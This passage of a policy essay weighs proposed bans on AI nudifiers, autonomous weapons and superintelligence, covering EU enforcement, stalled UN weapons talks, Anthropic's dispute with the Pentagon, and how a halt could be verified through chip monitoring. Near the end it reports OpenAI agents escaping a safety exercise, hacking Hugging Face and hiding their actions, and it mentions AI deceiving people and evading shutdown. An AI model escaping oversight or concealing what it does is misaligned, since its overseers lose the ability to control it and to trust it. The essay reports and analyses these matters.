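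A single day is too short to judge whether the ban works, but most of the big sites did not leave the market voluntarily, even though the final text had been public since July. Only one of the ten appeared to be offline, and it was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

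Part of the delay is institutional. On the first day, Austria had still not named an enforcement authority, and Ireland's AI Office was five months old. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency, which, according to Koever, received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. The European Commission has direct powers over AI systems built into the largest online platforms, so it would be responsible for Grok on X. National authorities mostly handle small undressing sites.

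The Commission has started with companies that could cut nudifiers off from their customers, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of such tools. There is some evidence that these companies can limit that spread. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's app stores specifically aimed at making nudes. But a Google search immediately led to pages that reviewed and promoted nudifier websites.

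Mantzarlis found that the websites also relied on ordinary suppliers such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, and an EU ban that also covers "gateway" sites that direct people to nudifiers. Such duties would matter most against offshore operators, who can ignore a fine from a European regulator but still need someone to process their payments. The duties would not stop anyone who runs an altered open-weight model on their own computer.

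### Objections about vagueness and lawful speech

EDRi and its partners argue that the ban on intimate images could harm people it was never meant to affect, such as sex workers, researchers, content moderators and people who provide sexual health information. They also think the law's focus on identifiability and body parts distracts from the main wrong done to adults, which is the lack of consent. The bikini pictures support this point, because the ban does not cover them even if the woman shown finds the picture humiliating and never agreed to it.

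The law's preamble addresses part of the objection. It allows non-realistic art, medical uses and explicit images made with consent. It also says that the prohibitions are "closely tailored" and that general providers need only take reasonable and adequate measures. These limits protect a sex worker who generates pictures of herself from being treated as an offender.

They do less to ensure that any company will serve her. A company that runs a general image generator may have to defend its safeguards to a regulator if it allows her request and has misjudged her consent. If it refuses every request for nudity, it loses only some customers. The cheapest way to comply is therefore often to block lawful pictures along with unlawful ones, which is the over-filtering that EDRi fears. Better ways of verifying consent would reduce the problem but would also require people to give sensitive identity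 information to companies that make sexual images.

The groups' other main worry is liability for other people's misuse. A determined user can eventually trick almost any general model, so a rule that punished every failure would amount to a ban on general models. AlgorithmWatch, one of the signatories, warns that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large corporations, according to Koever. The final text addresses this worry by taking into account whether the misuse was foreseeable, whether the user had to make significant technical changes and whether the company had adequate safeguards. EDRi's paper acknowledges that these distinctions matter but is cautious about them because regulators have yet to show how they will apply them.

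EDRi also objects that EU-based companies can still develop systems they may not sell in the EU and export them elsewhere. The groups want a narrow definition of abuse, but on exports they want a wider ban than the one they criticise, so that European companies cannot profit from that abuse abroad.

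## Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty, whereas the EU banned nudifiers within months of the Grok scandal. About half the world's states want binding rules, but the United States and Russia do not, and either can block an agreement in the main forum for the talks. Surveys in many countries have found that more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them.

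### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that armies already use such weapons and that their users probably will not know exactly whom or what the weapons will strike.

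Many warships carry a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Sailors switch it on, and its computer then finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers its last 1.5 kilometres in less than five seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late. The gun fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but few people want to ban it, because it protects a crew and fires at objects, usually far from civilians.

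A drone that an army sends over a town to kill anyone carrying a rifle also fits the definition, but it has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a shotgun and recognize when a soldier is trying to surrender. Governments that want to ban the drone but not the gun need another criterion.

The definition also leaves out weapons that many people find just as troubling. A pilot may choose a tank on a video screen and let software steer the drone for the last kilometre, in case the enemy jams the radio link. Most definitions would exclude this drone because a person chose the target. They would also exclude software that recommends targets for a person to approve, however brief the review. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers using Lavender, a system that marked suspected militants in Gaza, often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied that it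 relied on the software in this way.

A government can also support a ban but define the weapon so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. In a 2022 working paper, China listed the features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including having no human control at any stage, being impossible to switch off, and killing indiscriminately. Few militaries would want to buy such a weapon. A drone that hunts for targets would not meet this description if its operator could call it back.

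None of these weapons needs a frontier model, and the first naval guns of this kind are older than modern machine learning. A ban would therefore apply to the whole weapon and leave the underlying model legal.

### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross has proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which an army may use them. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.

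| Weapon | Probable result under the Red Cross version |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed, with supervision |
| A drone that circles over a battlefield for an hour and attacks any radar it detects | Allowed, with limits on area and time |
| A drone that searches a town for people with rifles | Prohibited, because it targets people |
| A swarm that keeps learning after launch, so that nobody can foresee what it will attack | Prohibited, because it is unpredictable |
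| A drone that attacks a tank its pilot has selected | Not covered |

The ban on unpredictable weapons would change less than it seems, because the laws of war already require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. An army that cannot predict what its weapon will hit can hardly do either. A treaty could make this clearer, but a state that rejects it can argue, as Russia does, that existing law already covers the problem.

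The ban on targeting people would be new, because soldiers are normally lawful targets. It would apply according to what a weapon is designed to target, so a drone that hunts tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews. The ban would also cover some weapons that pose little danger to civilians, such as a sentry gun guarding a fenced minefield between two armies. Supporters accept this partly on moral grounds. A Red Cross expert quoted by JURIST said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A sceptic could answer that killing people with artillery shells is no more respectful.

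### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but no state can veto them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the vote count for the first resolution. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports the second, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* covers the third.

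| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The six states that voted against in 2025 were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on each text before the full Assembly does, approved a new resolution with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

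The totals have changed little since 2024, but some important countries have changed sides. The United States voted for the first resolution in committee in 2023, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). India voted against it, according to Computer Weekly, but neither opposed the December 2025 resolution nor abstained.

A government could vote for these resolutions and still reject every proposed prohibition. In 2025 the Assembly only asked the states negotiating in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and voluntary declarations, "with a view to future negotiations". A better measure of support comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, which counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one in November 2026. That is about 65 fewer than voted for the October resolution.

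### The review conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively cruel or indiscriminate. It has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Even so, members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had made much use of them.

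António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. In September an expert group agreed on a text that defined them. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards treaty talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November, start negotiating a binding protocol.

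Russia held up the agenda at the start of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text then became weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he bases some of his account on what delegates told him.

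A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put all its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres had asked the delegates that week for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

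The final decision lets the expert group "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Israel also opposed talks on regulating these weapons, according to Reuters' *Israel, Russia, US oppose UN members talks about regulating 'killer robots'* (2026).

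Diplomats and campaigners disagreed about how bad this was. Julien Thöni, the presiding Swiss ambassador, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that the glass was either half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The pessimists have the better case, because Russia, which refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the United States can each block whatever the group produces in 2028.

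Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as they have before. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the consensus system, and the General Assembly launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025 that treaty had 74 members, none of which had nuclear weapons. The landmine treaty has changed the behaviour of many more armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members could face the same pressure to leave in the next war.

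### Arguments for a ban

**Nobody may be accountable.** Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle and kills him. The commander did not choose him as a target, the programmer knew nothing about the attack, and a court cannot try the drone. Prosecutors in war crimes cases usually have to prove that someone intended the crime or knowingly took the risk, so the court might convict no one.

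Many people argue that the law could hold a commander responsible for choosing to launch an autonomous drone over a village. This seems right, but it requires a new rule on what a commander must know about a weapon before using it. Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after software misidentified the aircraft as missiles. The batteries had human crews, but they had only moments to question the software's identification.

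**Wars could start or grow by accident.** Governments listed an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among their concerns in the 2025 resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. If two armies place autonomous weapons along a border, one false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before any officer has time to respond.

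Replacing soldiers with machines can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an uncrewed drone. Because people made that decision and had hours to think about it, the example supports the case for uncrewed aircraft more than the case for weapons that fire without human approval.

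**Mass killing could require few people and little money.** Flying 10,000 drones at once takes 10,000 pilots if each drone needs its own, but a few people can launch them all if the drones find their own targets. At an assumed price of $1,000 each, the drones would cost $10 million, which is less than a single fighter jet often costs. A militia or a dictator could then carry out a massacre without persuading thousands of soldiers to take part.

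Jammers, nets and interceptors would stop only some of the drones. Militias would ignore a treaty, but they mostly use weapons that others make, so a ban on production would make these drones harder for them to buy. This argument applies only to weapons that target people, so it supports the two-tier proposal better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

### Arguments against a ban

**Machines might make fewer mistakes.** Software does not panic, get tired or take revenge, and a drone can wait for a clearer view where a frightened soldier would shoot. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

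Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would do so in a real war, where enemies disguise themselves and situations arise that the software's makers did not foresee. Most of the benefit is also available without full autonomy. For example, software can warn a pilot that a target looks like an ambulance and still leave the decision to the pilot. The exception is when the enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot, because a drone that needs approval then becomes useless while an autonomous one can continue. This is probably the best military argument against a ban, and it matters most to a country already under attack.

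Opponents of a ban argue that rivals would cheat, and that a government that gives up autonomous weapons could lose to one that has kept them. Autonomous drones, unlike biological weapons, are useful on an ordinary battlefield, so states that complied would give up more than they did under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters answer that armies also have reason to want limits, since a rival's drones threaten their soldiers, and that each side can deter cheating by threatening to resume production if the other does. This deterrence works only if each side can tell what the other is doing.

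**Inspectors cannot see whether a weapon is autonomous.** A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may look exactly like one that doesn't. An army could remove the approval requirement with a software update and restore it before an inspector arrived. Governments could require weapons to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack, but they would have to show those records, and perhaps the software, to their enemies. Investigators could also examine wreckage or intercept signals after a suspicious attack, though this would rarely prove that no person had been involved.

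The difficulty of inspection cannot fully explain the deadlock, because nearly every state joined the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections. States seem willing to accept an unverifiable ban when they don't much want the weapon, but many of them want autonomous weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one much narrower limit. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans need to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance.

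The statement was easy to accept because neither country appeared to want a computer to start a nuclear war. It covers only the final decision, so it does not stop either country from using AI to analyse satellite warnings or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on that advice.

Wider wording soon lost support. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear forces and carry their communications, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine states believed to have nuclear weapons voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China did not vote against it. Three years earlier, the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised to keep humans in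 control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. They apparently did not want other states to define the scope of that promise.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Without a treaty, some of the limits on military AI come from the companies that sell it. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military was already using, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its models in defence work.

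Anthropic's position amounted to a conditional ban on use, which would end once the technology was good enough. In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who should decide, because officials did not want a supplier adding its own rules. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not forbid autonomous weapons.

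The courts have reached different conclusions because the Pentagon used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

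A victory for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon would not keep AI out of autonomous weapons, because it would protect only one company's right to refuse, and the Pentagon could buy from another. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said that its agreement also included limits on autonomous weapons, but a contract binds only its parties, and they can renegotiate it without asking anyone else.

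## Superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in both the US Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Lawmakers cannot examine a superintelligence before deciding what to forbid, as they can with autonomous drones and nudifiers, which already exist. Some proposed definitions would cover nothing that exists today, while others might already cover the best commercial chatbots.

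### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the statement uses the strict definition of superintelligence, which is AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

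The signatories had little else in common. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Three of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not call for a halt to development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the companies were still racing to build superintelligence. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

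Even the signatories disagreed about the goal. Bengio explained what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect someone to build it eventually. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building it immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. All three could sign because the wording was conditional, but a permanent ban would probably divide them.

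The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree, or how much public support is enough. If a respected minority of researchers never accepted that superintelligence was safe, the moratorium could last for ever. Moore would find that more acceptable than Bengio would.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two definitions:

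- it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks
- it is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity

The first definition was broader three weeks earlier, in Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model that only equalled people at many tasks would have been illegal under the summary but might be legal under the later text.

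The bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that might appear before superintelligence does. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover almost any capable chatbot, since a user can ask one to bluff in a game.

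A separate pause would begin at once for "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands.

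The sponsors compare the maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence.

The condition for ending the pause gives the president a great deal of power. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or could quickly fill them with people who favour permissive rules. A fixed end date that Congress could vote to extend would stop a president from prolonging the pause this way, but it would give companies a date to wait for.

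Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Others who worry about superintelligence do not support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

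The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026 and will lapse with it, but Sanders and Casar can introduce it again in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the Democrats' victory in November made strong AI legislation much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he vetoed the bill, it would need a two-thirds vote in each house to become law.

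### Whether current models already qualify

The phrase "match or exceed" in the September summary could be awkward for the sponsors. A permanent ban in those words would cover products already on sale if the frontier models of December 2026 match people across a broad range of tasks.

Some results suggest that they do. In October 2026 an internal Claude model, working without human input, found an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some logic problems are (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026). No human had done this. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, according to ARC Prize, the test's creator (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Humans could solve all of the environments when the test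 launched.

Recent models fell short at ordinary office work, however. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

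These findings are compatible because they compare the models with different people. An average adult would also fail most of Epoch's tasks and would not refute a famous hypothesis. Neither wording of the bill, as the sponsors and reporters have described it, specifies which people a model should be compared with. Suppose a regulator tested a model in 20 domains. The numbers of wins below are invented, but they show how much the result would depend on who the model is compared with.

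| Human yardstick | Domains in which the model wins | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | Beats humans in "most" domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 18 of 20 | Banned | Banned |
| Trained professional | 9 of 20 | Arguable | Legal |
| Best person in the world | 2 of 20 | Legal | Legal |

The regulator would also have to choose the 20 domains. Splitting mathematics into ten domains would make the same model look superhuman, while adding more jobs with long projects and changing instructions would make it look ordinary.

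On the published evidence, a prosecutor using the September summary would have a plausible case against both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The case would be harder to prove under the text introduced on 23 September, unless a court compared the models with an average adult. Neither model is close to meeting the strict definition in the 2025 statement.

The part of the summary about easy modification would widen the ban again. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The surrounding software greatly changed what the model could do. A developer could therefore test a model, find it safely below the legal limit, and later learn that a customer had pushed it over with better software.

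### Defining a ban by the disaster it should prevent

The bill's second definition avoids comparisons with humans, but it creates a different problem because it prohibits a capability that it describes only by the catastrophe it could cause. The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, uses a similar method throughout. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

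A jury that followed the usual standard of proof would probably acquit a laboratory director charged with building a system able to disempower humanity. Expert witnesses for the prosecution and the defense would disagree about whether the system could do it, and nobody could run the experiment that would settle the question. The disaster itself could prove the charge, but a trial might no longer be possible by then.

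Vague criminal laws are also unfair to the people who have to obey them. US courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a possible 20-year sentence would give judges more reason to be strict about clarity. A vague ban might discourage safety testing, because a company that looks for dangerous abilities creates evidence against itself.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law often punishes people for creating a risk. A driver who speeds through a village can be guilty of dangerous driving even if nobody is hurt. ControlAI's draft would similarly punish anyone who recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence. The reply is only partly convincing, because courts know a great deal about the risks of speeding but have no experience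 with superintelligence.

Baroness Lloyd, a British technology minister, told the House of Lords in January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government later declined to support Sobel's bill, saying that it was not the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

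Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch", a power for ministers to order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* includes another definition based on outcomes, covering AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A loose definition causes fewer problems here than in a criminal law, because a minister needs less certainty to order an emergency shutdown than a jury needs to convict someone.

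### Measurable precursors

Nuclear agreements rarely depend on opinions about what a device might do, and an inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing what its owner intends. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough to make a bomb. Inspectors use these figures to determine how much missing material they need to be able to detect. The figures are not legal limits on what a country may own.

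A ban on superintelligence could likewise forbid or restrict things that tend to come before it. Both bills try to do this, though some of the precursors they target are much easier to measure than others.

| Precursor | Bill | Can a regulator measure it? | Legitimate activity it might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with at least 10^25 operations | US | Yes, from the chips and the time used | A large model for medical research |
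| Ability to help design weapons of mass destruction | US | Partly, as the disputes over biological uplift show | Vaccine and drug design |
| Ability to deceive people | US | Poorly, because a model can write fiction or bluff in a game | Almost any capable chatbot |
| Ability to break into computers independently | British | Yes, in a controlled test | Security testing for hospitals and banks |
| Ability to obtain money or credit independently | British | Partly | Sales and trading software |
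| AI research by systems with little human direction | British | Partly, from records of who approved what | Research on making AI safer |

The last row could be the most restrictive in practice. ControlAI's draft would make it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to pursue AI that does a substantial part of AI research on its own. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, in small open models, and that the agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The draft might make the same project illegal in Britain, even though its purpose was safety. The company could avoid this by having a person approve the goals and methods before each important stage, but if agents worked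 through dozens of stages a day, that person might approve them without reading them.

Thresholds based on measurable precursors, such as computing power, also go out of date. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling, so a number written into law would gradually stop matching the danger, and the regulator would need the authority to change it. The 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium does not have this problem, because the physics of a bomb does not change.

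### How inspectors could check a halt

Training a large model takes many specialised chips, and only a few dozen advanced factories make the leading ones. In this respect AI is easier to inspect than biology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore treat chips as the main point of control in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that favours a halt.

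Governments would first have to find the chips by tracking shipments from manufacturers. They would then move most of the chips into registered data centres, where inspectors could check the number of chips against sales records. Finally, they would either switch the chips off or monitor how they were used. For example, inspectors could limit the connections between machines, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. To find secret sites, governments could look for unusual electricity use, spy on suspected projects and protect employees who report violations.

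Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each method is. They see no technological obstacles to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or verifying that a chip factory has shut down. Gathering chips into registered centres would take significant work. There are no working prototypes yet of chips that report their own location or enforce limits on how people use them. These ratings cover only technology, not the political question of whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres or the United States would let in Chinese ones.

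A simpler plan is to stop making advanced AI chips. Rival states could check this with satellites and electricity records, without seeing each other's software. Barnett and colleagues think this could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough. But it would not affect the chips companies had already bought, and that stock has grown rapidly since their paper appeared.

Inspectors would probably find very large training projects but might miss smaller ones. If one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, training with 10^25 operations would take that chip about 317 years. A thousand chips could finish in about four months, using 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes. A project a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips and 150 megawatts to finish in the same time. The larger project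 would be hard to hide, but the smaller one might fit in an ordinary warehouse.

### Algorithmic progress and secret projects

As training methods improve, small projects become more dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year and 4.6 × 10^22 in three years. Five of the chips in the example could then do in four months what a thousand do now, and a treaty that monitored only large data centres would miss a project that small.

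Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A legal threshold at 10^26 would therefore have missed some of the most capable models. The lower threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover more of them, but also more models that are far from the frontier.

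A halt might slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a government could not rely on this slowdown for decades. Barnett and colleagues think that authorities might eventually have to ban some lines of research, track key researchers and monitor their computers. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand government authority.

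Secret projects could also start from existing models. A country that already had a powerful model, or had stolen one, could train it further using far fewer chips than it would need to train a new one from scratch. Anyone could do the same with an open-weight model. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people run and adapt models, as well as how they train new ones.

Imperfect verification can still be useful, because a laboratory that has to hide cannot easily recruit, buy chips or publish its results, and so would probably progress more slowly than today's companies. How much this helps depends on how close the world is to superintelligence. Inspectors have a good chance of catching the last step if it needs a huge training run, but almost none if it needs only a clever idea and a few hundred chips.

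### Arguments for a ban

The main argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that a failure could be permanent. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), when Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to hide what they were doing.

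Opponents can answer that the attack exposed poor security at one company, which better security could fix. They can add that people survived the attack, investigated it and learned from it, as they do after plane crashes. These answers work only while AI systems are too weak to stop people from correcting them. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If so, the low risk from current models is little reason to expect low risk from much stronger ones.

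Supporters also argue that people can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, can work without being able to negotiate contracts or write software. Moore wants "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems.

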